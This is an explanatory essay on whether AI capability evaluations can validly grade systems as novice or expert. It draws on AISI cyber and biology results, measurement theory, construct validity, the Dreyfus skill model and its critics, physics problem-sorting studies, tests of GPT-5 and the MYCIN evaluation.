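# Whether AI capability evaluations can grade systems on a novice-to-expert scale

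## What it means to call an AI system a novice or an expert

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually by scoring its output on set tasks. Evaluators often summarise the result with a grade borrowed from human working life, such as "at apprentice level", "at PhD level" or "above the 90th percentile of professionals". People can follow such a grade without technical knowledge, which helps to explain why it appeals to governments and the press. Its meaning is less clear, because "expert" can describe how someone works, how they compare with other people, or how hard a job they have finished.

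The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, gave a grade of this type in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI reported that it had that year tested the first model able to complete "expert-level" cybersecurity tasks, meaning tasks for which a human practitioner would typically need more than ten years of experience.

### Stage, rank and task level

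AISI's statement could mean that the model now works the way an expert does. "Expert" is then a stage, a grade that describes how a performer works, for example by following rules or by recognising situations. The stages that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described, from the rule-bound novice to the intuitive expert, are grades of this type. The statement could also mean that the model outscores most security professionals. That would make "expert" a rank, which gives a performer's position among a named group of people.

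AISI staff sort cybersecurity tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a human would need, and they observed a model completing tasks from the top level. "Expert" here is a task level, meaning a grade that evaluators give to a task according to the experience, skill or time a person would need for it.

These readings are easy to confuse. The UK government's press release about the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the expert-level cybersecurity result under a sentence about systems "matching or surpassing human experts in some areas". That sentence is supported by AISI's chemistry and biology tests, in which AISI compared the models' scores with those of human specialists. The cybersecurity result is based on task levels instead, and readers would have trouble noticing the change.

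A hypothetical example shows how much the three grades can differ. Suppose a security test has 20 tasks: ten at apprentice level, six at practitioner level and four at expert level. A program attempts each task by trying the 300 known faults on a checklist in turn until one fits. It completes five apprentice tasks, two practitioner tasks and one expert task, eight in all. Fifty working professionals take the same test. Their median score is 12, and only nine of them score lower than the program. The expert task it completes involves a rare fault that people usually need a decade of practice to spot, but the program finds it because it is number 212 on the checklist.

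| Reading | What would settle it | Grade of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Observation of how the program reaches its answers | Novice: it applies a list of rules |
| Rank | Scores of a named group of people on the same test | 18th percentile of the fifty professionals |
| Task level | A rating for each task and a record of which tasks the program completes | Expert, on one task |

Each grade can also change while the other two stay the same. If the evaluators compared the program with fifty first-year students instead of the professionals, it might rank at the 90th percentile without any change to its code. If they replaced the checklist with a neural network that returns the same eight answers, the scores would be identical, but the stage would become an open question again. And if they decided that the rare fault had become textbook material, they would lower the level of that task,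 and the program would lose its expert grade.

### Benchmarks, baselines and ceilings

Many grades start from a benchmark, which is a fixed, reusable set of items (single questions or tasks) with a scoring rule. To turn a benchmark score into a rank, an evaluator needs a human baseline, which is the measured score of a group of people (the reference group) on the same test.

AISI's biology result comes from a test of more than 280 open-ended questions. The reference group was people with doctorates in relevant fields "or equivalent professionals", which could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy. Their baseline score was 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% of the available marks. So "well beyond PhD-level expertise" here means a large lead over the reference group on a deliberately difficult test, but still well short of full marks.

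A grade applies only to the version of a system that was tested and the conditions of the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI found that a later version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. Each attempt in the April tests was limited to 100 million tokens (units of the text a system reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the same model might have done better with a larger budget.

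Tests also saturate, meaning that scores get so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. A recent example, from December, is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network therefore separates Sol from the two newer models but cannot rank those two. A scale that ends at "expert" has the same limitation, because all systems that complete everything at the top level receive the same grade, however much they differ.

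### Order without distance

"Novice", "apprentice" and "expert" come in an order, but there is a classic objection to numbering them and calculating with the numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set it out in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which distinguishes scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, so any new numbers will do as long as harder minerals still get higher ones. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the steps are also equal. The only permissible changes are then of the form *x′ = ax + b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, with *a* positive if warmer temperatures are to keep higher numbers.

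The mean of a set of grades depends on the distance between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Suppose two evaluators average the grades of two imaginary systems across three branches of security. One evaluator numbers the four levels from 1 to 4. The other uses the years of experience at which each level begins, roughly 0, 1, 3 and 10 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Both numberings preserve the order of the levels, but they can rank the two systems differently.

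| | Web security | Cryptography | Reverse engineering | Mean, levels as 1–4 | Mean, levels as years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | non-expert | non-expert | expert | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| System B | apprentice | apprentice | practitioner | 2.3 | 1.7 |

System B is ahead by the first method and System A by the second, and nothing in the grades favours either method. The median avoids this problem because it is "non-expert" for A and "apprentice" for B, whatever numbers the evaluator picks. Years measure time in equal steps, but the first three years in a job may add far more skill than years ten to thirteen. Percentile ranks also have uneven steps. Where many people have similar scores, a few extra marks can move a system from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but the same few marks may make no difference near the top.

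Not everyone accepts the ban on averaging ordinal data. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists routinely broke it, often with fruitful results. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues that the choice of statistic should depend on the question and on experience with real data, and that statisticians had generally rejected rules like Stevens's. However, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordinal data as equal-step numbers can produce false findings, hide real differences and even reverse the true order of two groups. Averaging over several ordinal measures did not fix these errors.

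These positions are closer than they look. A mean of grades may well lead to the right conclusion, but readers can't tell from the mean alone when it doesn't. Evaluations of AI systems can easily avoid this problem by reporting the percentage of tasks completed at each level separately, as AISI does in its cybersecurity results. Saying that a model completes 73% of expert-level tasks requires no assumption about the distance between practitioner and expert.

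### Construct validity

A carefully calculated score is not useful if the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test against it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the term "construct validity", which both fields now use for the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures.

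*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Both the metric and the task can fail to capture the phenomenon. A model might reason correctly but lose the mark because its answer is in the wrong format, or it might answer correctly without reasoning because the problem was in its training data.

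Validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so the same result can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Completing expert-level tasks is fairly direct evidence for a claim about task level. It is evidence for a claim about rank only if someone has also tested people, and it is very weak evidence for a claim about stage, as the example of the program with the checklist shows.

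Words normally used to describe people make this harder because readers already have expectations about what they imply. When an employer calls an engineer an expert, colleagues assume that the engineer can also handle the field's routine work. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with words such as "reasoning", which researchers now apply to language models. The paper favours one of several rival accounts of construct validity. On that account, researchers first use a theory to specify how a measure of one quality should correlate with measures of others (the "nomological network"), then check whether those correlations appear. Correlations that hold among people may not hold among AI systems, so researchers have to check them again.

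### Four conditions for a valid grade

A grade on a novice-to-expert scale can be valid only if the skill and the reference group or task level are defined, the scale's ordering holds for machines as well as people, and the grade predicts performance on new tasks.

A novice or expert grade needs a defined skill, but benchmark designers often neglect to define one. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Cybersecurity" is also a loose term. AISI's graded tasks include cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering, and a person can be very good at one of these and mediocre at another, so an expert grade for "cyber" needs to come with a list of the skills it covers.

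A percentile is meaningless unless the evaluator says who the people in the comparison group are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had during the test. Many benchmarks report much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the human participants. Task levels need the same care, because they are defined mostly by years of experience and even small inconsistencies matter. AISI equated "apprentice" with less than one year of experience in its December 2025 report and with roughly one to three years in July 2026. The government's press release gave the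 expert level as "up to 10 years" instead of more than ten.

People and machines are most likely to differ in whether success on harder tasks predicts success on easier ones. If a person completes a task that takes ten years to learn, one can safely guess that they will complete most of the one-year tasks, so a single grade summarises a great deal. That guess is unsafe for a system with a jagged profile, meaning one that does some tasks that experts find hard and fails some that most people find easy. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on AIME did not predict success with larger numbers, which language models handled badly but a human contestant would find merely tedious. AISI saw something similar in biology in 2025, when models that beat doctorate holders on written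 questions still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

Prediction is the most demanding of the four, and it partly tests the others. The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have used, and a grade matters mainly for what it implies about the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) estimates capabilities from one collection of benchmark results, then tests how accurately those estimates predict scores on benchmarks of a different kind. The new tasks must be ones the system has not seen, and it may have seen published items during training. They should also resemble the work that the grade brings to mind, which can differ from benchmark tasks more than it may seem. Mythos Preview's 73% came from expert-level tasks that, in AISI's words, "only test specific skills in isolation",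 whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's simulated networks were closer to a real attack, but they had no active defenders, and AISI declined to predict from them whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

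## Theories of how people become experts

To grade a system by stage, an evaluator needs a theory of how experts work differently from novices. An influential one comes from Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a short report for the US Air Force. They wrote it to improve training, because they believed that an instructor who knows a student's stage can teach what the student needs for the next one. The report covers "directed" learning, in which the student learns from a teacher or a manual, and does not cover learning by imitation and trial and error.

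### Four functions and five stages

The model starts from four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. Recollection concerns the elements that a performer picks out. At first these are non-situational, such as the reading on a dial, which a person can recognise without any experience of the field. Later they include patterns that people learn to recognise only from examples. Recognition concerns how the elements fit together. A performer may take them one at a time (decomposed) or see a whole situation in which some matter more than others (holistic). Decision is the step from the situation to an action. The performer may reason from a principle (analytical), or the action may simply come to mind (intuitive). Awareness is either monitoring, in which performers watch what they are doing, or absorption, in which they stop watching.

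Four functions with two forms each could combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The Dreyfuses allow only five, because they hold that each function can reach its sophisticated form only after all those above it in the table have. Each stage therefore differs from the previous one in only one function.

| Function | Novice | Competent | Proficient | Expert | Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
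| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

This is a bold claim because it implies that the other eleven combinations never occur. A person who acted intuitively while still seeing the situation piece by piece would be a counterexample.

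A student pilot first learns to read the instruments and to move the controls in response to the readings and to simple visual cues, such as the angle of the horizon. At this stage the pilot follows stated rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience of flying. After practice in real flights, the pilot becomes competent and can recognise patterns such as "verging on stall conditions". According to the Dreyfuses, an instructor can teach these patterns only by pointing out good examples, because a list of features will not convey them. The competent pilot knows guidelines for correcting each problem but treats all the patterns as equally important.

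A proficient pilot sees the landing as a whole, focusing on the aircraft's height and angle on the approach and hardly noticing the ground beyond the far end of the runway. That ground becomes crucial if the approach goes so badly that the pilot may have to abandon it and go around. The proficient pilot still works out the right correction from memorised principles, which the report calls maxims. An expert has met so many situations that recognising one immediately prompts the response. Pilots told the Dreyfuses that at this stage they no longer feel that they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying, and that they fly worse if they stop to reflect on it. Masters have no mental capacity beyond that of experts, but they have moments of absorption in which the energy they normally use to monitor their flying goes into the flying itself.

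### How the stages changed

By 1986, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published *Mind over Machine*, their five stages were novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The fullest recent version, *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus (2021), restores mastery as a sixth stage.

The new names do not correspond to the old ones. An advanced beginner recognises patterns from experience but has no sense of which matter most, which is close to what "competent" meant in 1980. A competent performer now chooses a goal or plan, which makes some details important and others safe to ignore. A competent cook, for example, may decide to have the cold salad ready before the hot pasta and organise everything else around that. Proficient performers don't need to choose, because a way of seeing the situation occurs to them. Rousse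 and Dreyfus also redefine mastery. They treat absorption, or "flow", as a passing state that any expert may enter, and reserve "master" for experts who experiment beyond what normally works. They also give emotional involvement a larger role. Novices are detached and can blame a bad result on the rules, while competent performers feel responsible for how their choices turn out.

A pilot who notices an approaching stall but can't set priorities is competent on the 1980 list but an advanced beginner on the 2021 list. Anyone who uses these names for a grading scale has to say which list they mean.

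Experts in this sense are also very common. Rousse and Dreyfus apply the model to driving and to walking down a crowded street, and most adults are experts at the second. They respond to kerbs and other pedestrians without working anything out, but this doesn't rank them above other walkers. The psychologist Fernand Gobet instead prefers to study fields such as chess and tennis, where researchers can measure whether an expert performs better than other people. In *Three Views on Expertise* (2017), he calls this performance-based expertise and distinguishes it from expertise by reputation, which bogus doctors can also have. He measures chess skill by rank, so the two sides of the debate don't always count the same people as experts.

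### The evidence behind the model

The Dreyfuses organised descriptions that performers had given of their own learning, and ran no experiments themselves. Their sources included an ethnographer's account of how he came to improvise jazz, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's research on how chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. They distrusted laboratory studies because they thought such studies remove the familiar surroundings that skill depends on, but they cited some laboratory findings that they thought supported their view.

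The psychologist Peter Wason devised a reasoning puzzle in which four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel also has an even number. Most choose A and 4, or only A. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 4 could. In a later experiment, 24 people tried an abstract version like this one and also a version in which they imagined sorting post. The rule was that a sealed letter must have a 5d stamp, and they had to pick which envelopes to turn over. The two versions have the same logical form, but 22 people solved the postal one and only seven solved the abstract one.

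The Dreyfuses took this result as a sign that human intelligence relies on concrete experience far more than on formal rules. The experiment shows that familiar content can matter more than logical form, so a test with abstract items may badly underestimate what people can do in their own field. It is weaker evidence for the stages, because nobody in the experiment became more skilled, and the Dreyfuses acknowledged that researchers disagreed about why the postal version was easier.

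The other finding came from the psychologists Konecni and Ebbesen, who studied how real judges set bail and passed sentence. In the laboratory, the judges followed published guidelines. When the researchers observed them unobtrusively in court, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The Dreyfuses concluded that experience had taught the judges to trust experts instead of applying rules.

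This is a problem for any test of expertise, because the test can change the method it is supposed to reveal. An evaluator who saw only the laboratory sessions would have classed the judges as rule-followers. The judges would also have scored well on agreement with the guidelines, but that score would have been a poor guide to their decisions in court. The evaluator would have had to watch them at work as well to discover this. However, the finding supports the Dreyfus model less than the paper suggests. "Do what the probation officer recommends" is also a simple rule, and a busy judge might adopt it without having any expert intuition.

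### Chunks, conscious reasons and practice

Gobet offers a more mechanical account of intuition, which he developed with Herbert Simon and later applied to expert intuition with Philippe Chassy. In this account, novices and experts alike can hold only about four items in visual short-term memory, and a chess player at either level can examine perhaps ten positions a minute. Experts get around these limits with chunks, familiar groups of elements that they perceive as one unit. A new chunk takes about eight seconds to form. Chunks that recur often can grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for the details that vary. With practice, a chunk or template becomes linked to an action, as in "given an open line, put a rook on it". An expert who recognises the pattern thinks of the move at once, then searches ahead through only a few promising continuations.

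On Gobet's account, an expert who acts without deliberating is still using a very large set of links between conditions and actions, some of which were never conscious. The Dreyfuses disagree, but in 1980 they conceded that no argument in principle rules out stored rules of this kind, and objected only that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them. Both theories predict fast, fluent action that the expert finds hard to explain, so observing such action cannot settle which is right. Even if Gobet is right, his experts do not follow rules in the way the novice pilot does, because recognising the patterns takes experience.

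The philosopher Barbara Montero takes nearly the opposite view from the Dreyfuses. With the chess master C. D. A. Evans, she argued in 2011 that experts consciously use rules of thumb and can give reasons for their moves. These rules range from general ones, such as "control the centre", to ones that apply to a single plan in one opening. Even sudden intuitions have reasons behind them. A player sees at once that a sacrifice will work because it usually does in positions of that type.

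Gobet accepts that some expert knowledge takes this form but doubts that experts know their own minds so well. He cites an experiment he ran with Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod, in which chess experts looked for the best move in a position with one familiar solution and one better, unusual solution. They all found the familiar one. When they were asked for a better one, they said they were looking, but their eye movements showed that they kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar solution. This result counts against Montero's trust in experts' reports and weakens the original evidence for the Dreyfus model, much of which consists of such reports.

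The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that elite performance depends on deliberate practice, which is effortful work on specific weaknesses with feedback. He thought such performance differs in kind from the automatic skill of everyday life. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* adds two conditions to structured practice: the field must be regular enough to learn, and feedback must be fast and accurate. Without these conditions, people can learn little from decades of work. This is a reason to be cautious about task levels defined by years of experience, such as those AISI uses in cybersecurity.

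### The dispute over search

The sharpest disagreement is about whether experts calculate. In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet (2018) wrote that the Dreyfuses deny that experts search ahead or think analytically, and that data on chess players had long shown otherwise. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. They pointed out that the brothers' own summary of expertise covers only normal conditions: "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". On this view, experts do deliberate when things are not normal. They added that strong chess masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move, so long calculation can't be crucial. By Gobet's estimate of search speed, ten seconds is enough to examine one or two positions.

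In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) argued that *Mind over Machine* contradicts itself by stating both that experts calculate when they deliberate and that they don't. He also returned to de Groot's study, in which chess players thought aloud while choosing a move. Every record showed the player searching through possible moves, including the records for a position that several players said resembled ones they knew.

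That last point is the strongest in the exchange, because if any deliberation by an expert proves that the situation wasn't normal, no observation could count against the Dreyfus model. A fair test needs an independent way to identify normal situations, and whether players find a position familiar is a reasonable criterion. The Dreyfuses could reply that being told to think aloud made the players deliberate, much as the laboratory seems to have made the judges follow rules. But the further they took this argument, the more doubt it would cast on their own interviews with pilots.

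Later versions of the model give deliberate thought a larger role. Rousse and Dreyfus describe experts who imagine alternatives or test the limits of a first impression, and who return to the methods of earlier stages when a situation is truly new. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, add that the model can accommodate Ericsson's findings, because experts who want to keep learning step back from fluent performance and practise with effort. They present it as one notable model among several and use it to discuss how novices can now skip its stages by working with AI. These changes make the model more plausible as a description of people but less useful for grading, since the same expert may work intuitively one minute and by rule the next. Gobet and Chassy also deny that there is any evidence for distinct stages. Both sides agree that experience lets people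 recognise typical situations quickly, and that much of an expert's work depends on this recognition.

### Sorting problems by principle

Some researchers have tried to observe the difference between experts and novices more directly. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students in physics (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices). They asked the students to group the problems, without using pencil or paper, by how they would solve them.

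The experts made 8.4 categories on average and the novices 8.6, and both sorted the cards nearly the same way a second time. They differed in which problems they put together. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems because both involved blocks on inclined planes. Six of the experts paired problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices, so speed is an unreliable sign of expertise, at least on tasks where the better answer takes more analysis.

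Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects and the physical laws separately, so that two problems could be almost identical in wording but need different laws. One novice sorted them entirely by surface features. A physics professor sorted all but one of them by the law the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between, grouping the problems by law but splitting those groups by the objects involved.

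In a further study, the researchers asked two experts and two novices to say all they could about problems of a given type, such as those with an inclined plane, and rewrote the answers as "if–then" rules. The experts' rules led to methods of solution, such as applying Newton's second law, while the novices' rules led at most to finding some unknown quantity, such as a mass. On this analysis, the experts still had rules, but better ones than the novices had. This fits Gobet's theory better than the Dreyfuses' theory, though the researchers chose the "if–then" form, and people may not store the knowledge that way.

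Later work suggests that sorting is less decisive evidence of expertise than it first seemed. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 students. None of the novices in the 1981 study had used Newton's second law or energy principles as a category. In the largest of the three classes, 180 students taking physics with calculus, 38% used Newton's second law and 73% used energy principles. Most of the problems were new, because only seven of the originals survive, but even on those seven, 18% of a less mathematical class used Newton's second law and 31% used energy principles. Mason and Singh concluded that it is wrong to call all introductory students novices. Many students evidently sort by principle while they are still far from being experts. An evaluator can therefore use sorting to rule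 out the crudest novice approach, but not to establish expertise.

### Routine and adaptive experts

Fluent performance can also hide a lack of understanding. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) distinguished routine experts, who perform a procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why it works. In their example of routine expertise, an amateur grows Saint Paulia flowers by following instructions in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control, and may get excellent results hundreds of times without knowing what the plants need. A farmer who has dealt with years of unusual weather and plant disease is more likely to become an adaptive expert, because these conditions keep forcing changes to the procedure.

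Routine skill can be extraordinary but narrow. Hatano and a colleague found that top abacus users, who calculate on an imagined abacus, could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards. But they could remember only about seven letters or names of fruit, which is normal. Anyone who tested them only with digits would have greatly overestimated their general memory.

Hatano and Inagaki give three signs of understanding: the performer can explain why a procedure works, judge whether a variation on it is sound, or modify it when conditions change. The first sign conflicts with the Dreyfus model, in which experts often can't explain what they do. A poor explanation therefore counts against adaptive expertise but is compatible with the Dreyfus expert stage. The other two signs avoid this conflict, since both theories expect an expert to cope with some change. Fixed benchmarks are a weak test of these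 two signs, because a system that has practised on thousands of items in one format has worked under constant conditions, and only a change in conditions will show whether it can do more.

### Tests on language models

Few researchers have applied these ideas to language models. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025) examines where OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking belongs between novice and expert. Kortemeyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich, gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his old final exams and asked it to sort them by how similar their solutions were, as in the 1981 study. It produced categories such as "Momentum & collisions" and "Circuits", which Kortemeyer judged relevant to the solutions and "not novice-like".

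That conclusion is appropriately cautious. The categories resemble the chapter titles of a physics textbook, which a model could learn by reading without being able to use the physics. Unlike the 20 problems in the second 1981 study, Kortemeyer's questions didn't separate the objects in a problem from the physical laws needed to solve it, and he reported no human sorting of the same questions. He also warns that the sorting experiment is notoriously hard to replicate.

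His other main test looked at how the model solved a problem. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in a lift with an upward cable tension *T* of 9,410 newtons, and the lift and scale have a mass of 815 kg. Students must find the reading on the scale, then find it again on the Moon with the same tension, and then on Earth with a 12 kg toddler in place of the woman. Novices tend to "plug and chug", meaning that they put numbers into a formula at once and carry the result into the next one. The model worked with symbols first. If *m* is the passenger's mass and *M* the total mass, the acceleration is *a = T/M − g*, so the reading is

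*N = m(g + a) = mT/M*.

Gravity cancels out, so the reading is 645 newtons on the Moon as well as on Earth. For the toddler, who has a fifth of the woman's mass, the formula gives 137 newtons. The tempting guess is a fifth of the original reading, or 129 newtons, but that ignores the change in total mass. When Kortemeyer told the model to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method stayed much the same.

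This is better evidence about process than an exam mark, because it includes the steps. But the model wrote those steps, and it may have learned to produce worked solutions in good style regardless of how it computes the answer. The eye-movement study showed a similar gap between what people reported and what they did. In Kortemeyer's last test, a survey of attitudes to physics, the model gave the expert-like answers in all five runs. He treats this as a simulation of expert attitudes, not as a sign that the model believes anything.

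*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) applies a different stage scheme, the "four stages of competence", to the training of language models. In this scheme, learners are first bad at a task without knowing it, then realise they are bad at it, then succeed with conscious effort, and finally succeed without effort. The paper reports that training follows this order. However, short reasoning is an ambiguous sign of mastery, because a model that has memorised the answers would not need long reasoning either.

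A third study, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), bears on whether anyone can put expert knowledge into words. In its experiment, human novices learned to respond to students' mistakes. Some received a three-step framework that researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Others received guidance that a language model had written after reading tutoring conversations with both expert and novice replies. The researchers then measured how far each novice's reply fell short, in usefulness and in caring, of an expert's reply in the same conversation. They concluded that the model could explain the experts better than the experts could. If so, some of what experts fail to put into words can be stated, which counts against the Dreyfus view that explicit guidance helps little beyond the competent stage. The result doesn't place the model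 at a stage as a tutor, because a model that explains expert tutoring well may still tutor poorly.

### What an evaluator would have to observe

The 1980 table suggests what an evaluator should look for. Three of the four functions are suited to experiments that change one thing and keep everything else the same.

| Function | What the evaluator changes | Sign of the sophisticated form |
|---|---|---|
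| Recollection | Surface details, but not the underlying situation | The response stays the same |
| Recognition | The goal, but not the details | Different details affect the response |
| Decision | The time or space for intermediate steps | The quality of the response holds up |

The example of the landing pilot shows how the second row would work. An evaluator could change the terrain beyond the runway, first during a normal approach and then when the pilot may have to go around. The change should matter little to a proficient pilot during the normal approach, but a great deal when a go-around is possible. Awareness is harder to test, because the Dreyfuses' evidence for absorption is performers' own reports, and it is unclear how much evidence a machine's report would provide.

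None of these experiments is conclusive for a machine. A program could pass the second with a separate list of rules for each goal. The third makes sense for people because conscious reasoning is slow, but a computer can apply a million rules in the time a pilot needs to notice a dial. Stopping a language model from writing out its steps does not show what happens inside the network. To tell intuition from very fast rule-following, the evaluator would need evidence about the internal computation as well as the behaviour.

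The evaluator also could not test one function and infer the others from the table, because the order of the stages is based on people who begin with explicit instruction. Rousse and Dreyfus allow that a talented musician who learns by tinkering may start as an advanced beginner, and there is even less reason to expect a neural network that learns from examples to start with rules. A machine might show any of the sixteen combinations, including the eleven that have no name. Experts also change their method in unfamiliar situations, so the evaluator could assign a stage only to performance on a certain type of task and would have to repeat the observations for other types.

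A score does not show how a student solved a problem. In the lift problem, a student who plugs in numbers at every step finds an acceleration of 0.954 metres per second squared on Earth and 8.794 on the Moon, then calculates a reading of 645 newtons both times. A student who derives the formula first also gets 645 newtons, and sees why the Moon makes no difference. Both receive full marks for these two parts, although Kortemeyer was using the habit of plugging in numbers to identify novices.

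## Programs and models that give expert answers by rule

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that gave doctors expert advice on choosing antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Anyone could inspect its method, which used a few hundred "if–then" rules that the researchers had drawn from specialists, published case series and hospital records. A doctor answered questions about a patient, and the program worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that could support it.

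One of MYCIN's meningitis rules had seven conditions, including that a spinal fluid test for the fungus cryptococcus had not come back positive. If all seven were true, MYCIN counted this as evidence of strength 0.5 that cryptococcus was not causing the infection. It combined the evidence from all the rules that applied, then chose drugs to cover the likely organisms.

### The blind test of MYCIN

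In the first two of MYCIN's three evaluations, specialists who knew they were judging a program approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later account by MYCIN's developers, explains that this figure was hard to interpret because it seemed low for an expert, but nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The developers also saw signs that the judges were stricter with a computer than they would have been with a human consultant.

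*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blind comparison that dealt with both problems and was first published in the medical journal JAMA. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people ranged from a medical student to five specialists on the faculty, and they had unlimited time and could consult any textbook. The treatment the hospital had actually given formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

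Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis judged the 100 prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

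| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
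| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident (junior hospital doctor) | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists, and ten cases are very few. Yu and colleagues concluded only that MYCIN compared favourably with them, which the results support.

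The study is also an early example of a human baseline that covers several levels of training. The student, the resident and the fellow scored in the expected order, but one specialist scored below the resident. The judges often disagreed. MYCIN failed to satisfy most judges in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone while at least half of the judges preferred two drugs. The five specialists averaged 55.5%, so most experts probably could not have reached the earlier approval rate of 75%, which had looked too low for an expert.

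### What the rules covered

Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN did well partly because it checked for risk factors for rare diseases every time. In one case, the patient had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis. Several human prescribers gave drugs that do not work against tuberculosis, or no drugs at all. MYCIN's rules were also more detailed than most physicians' knowledge of meningitis, and more up to date than any textbook. For one fungal case, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent journals.

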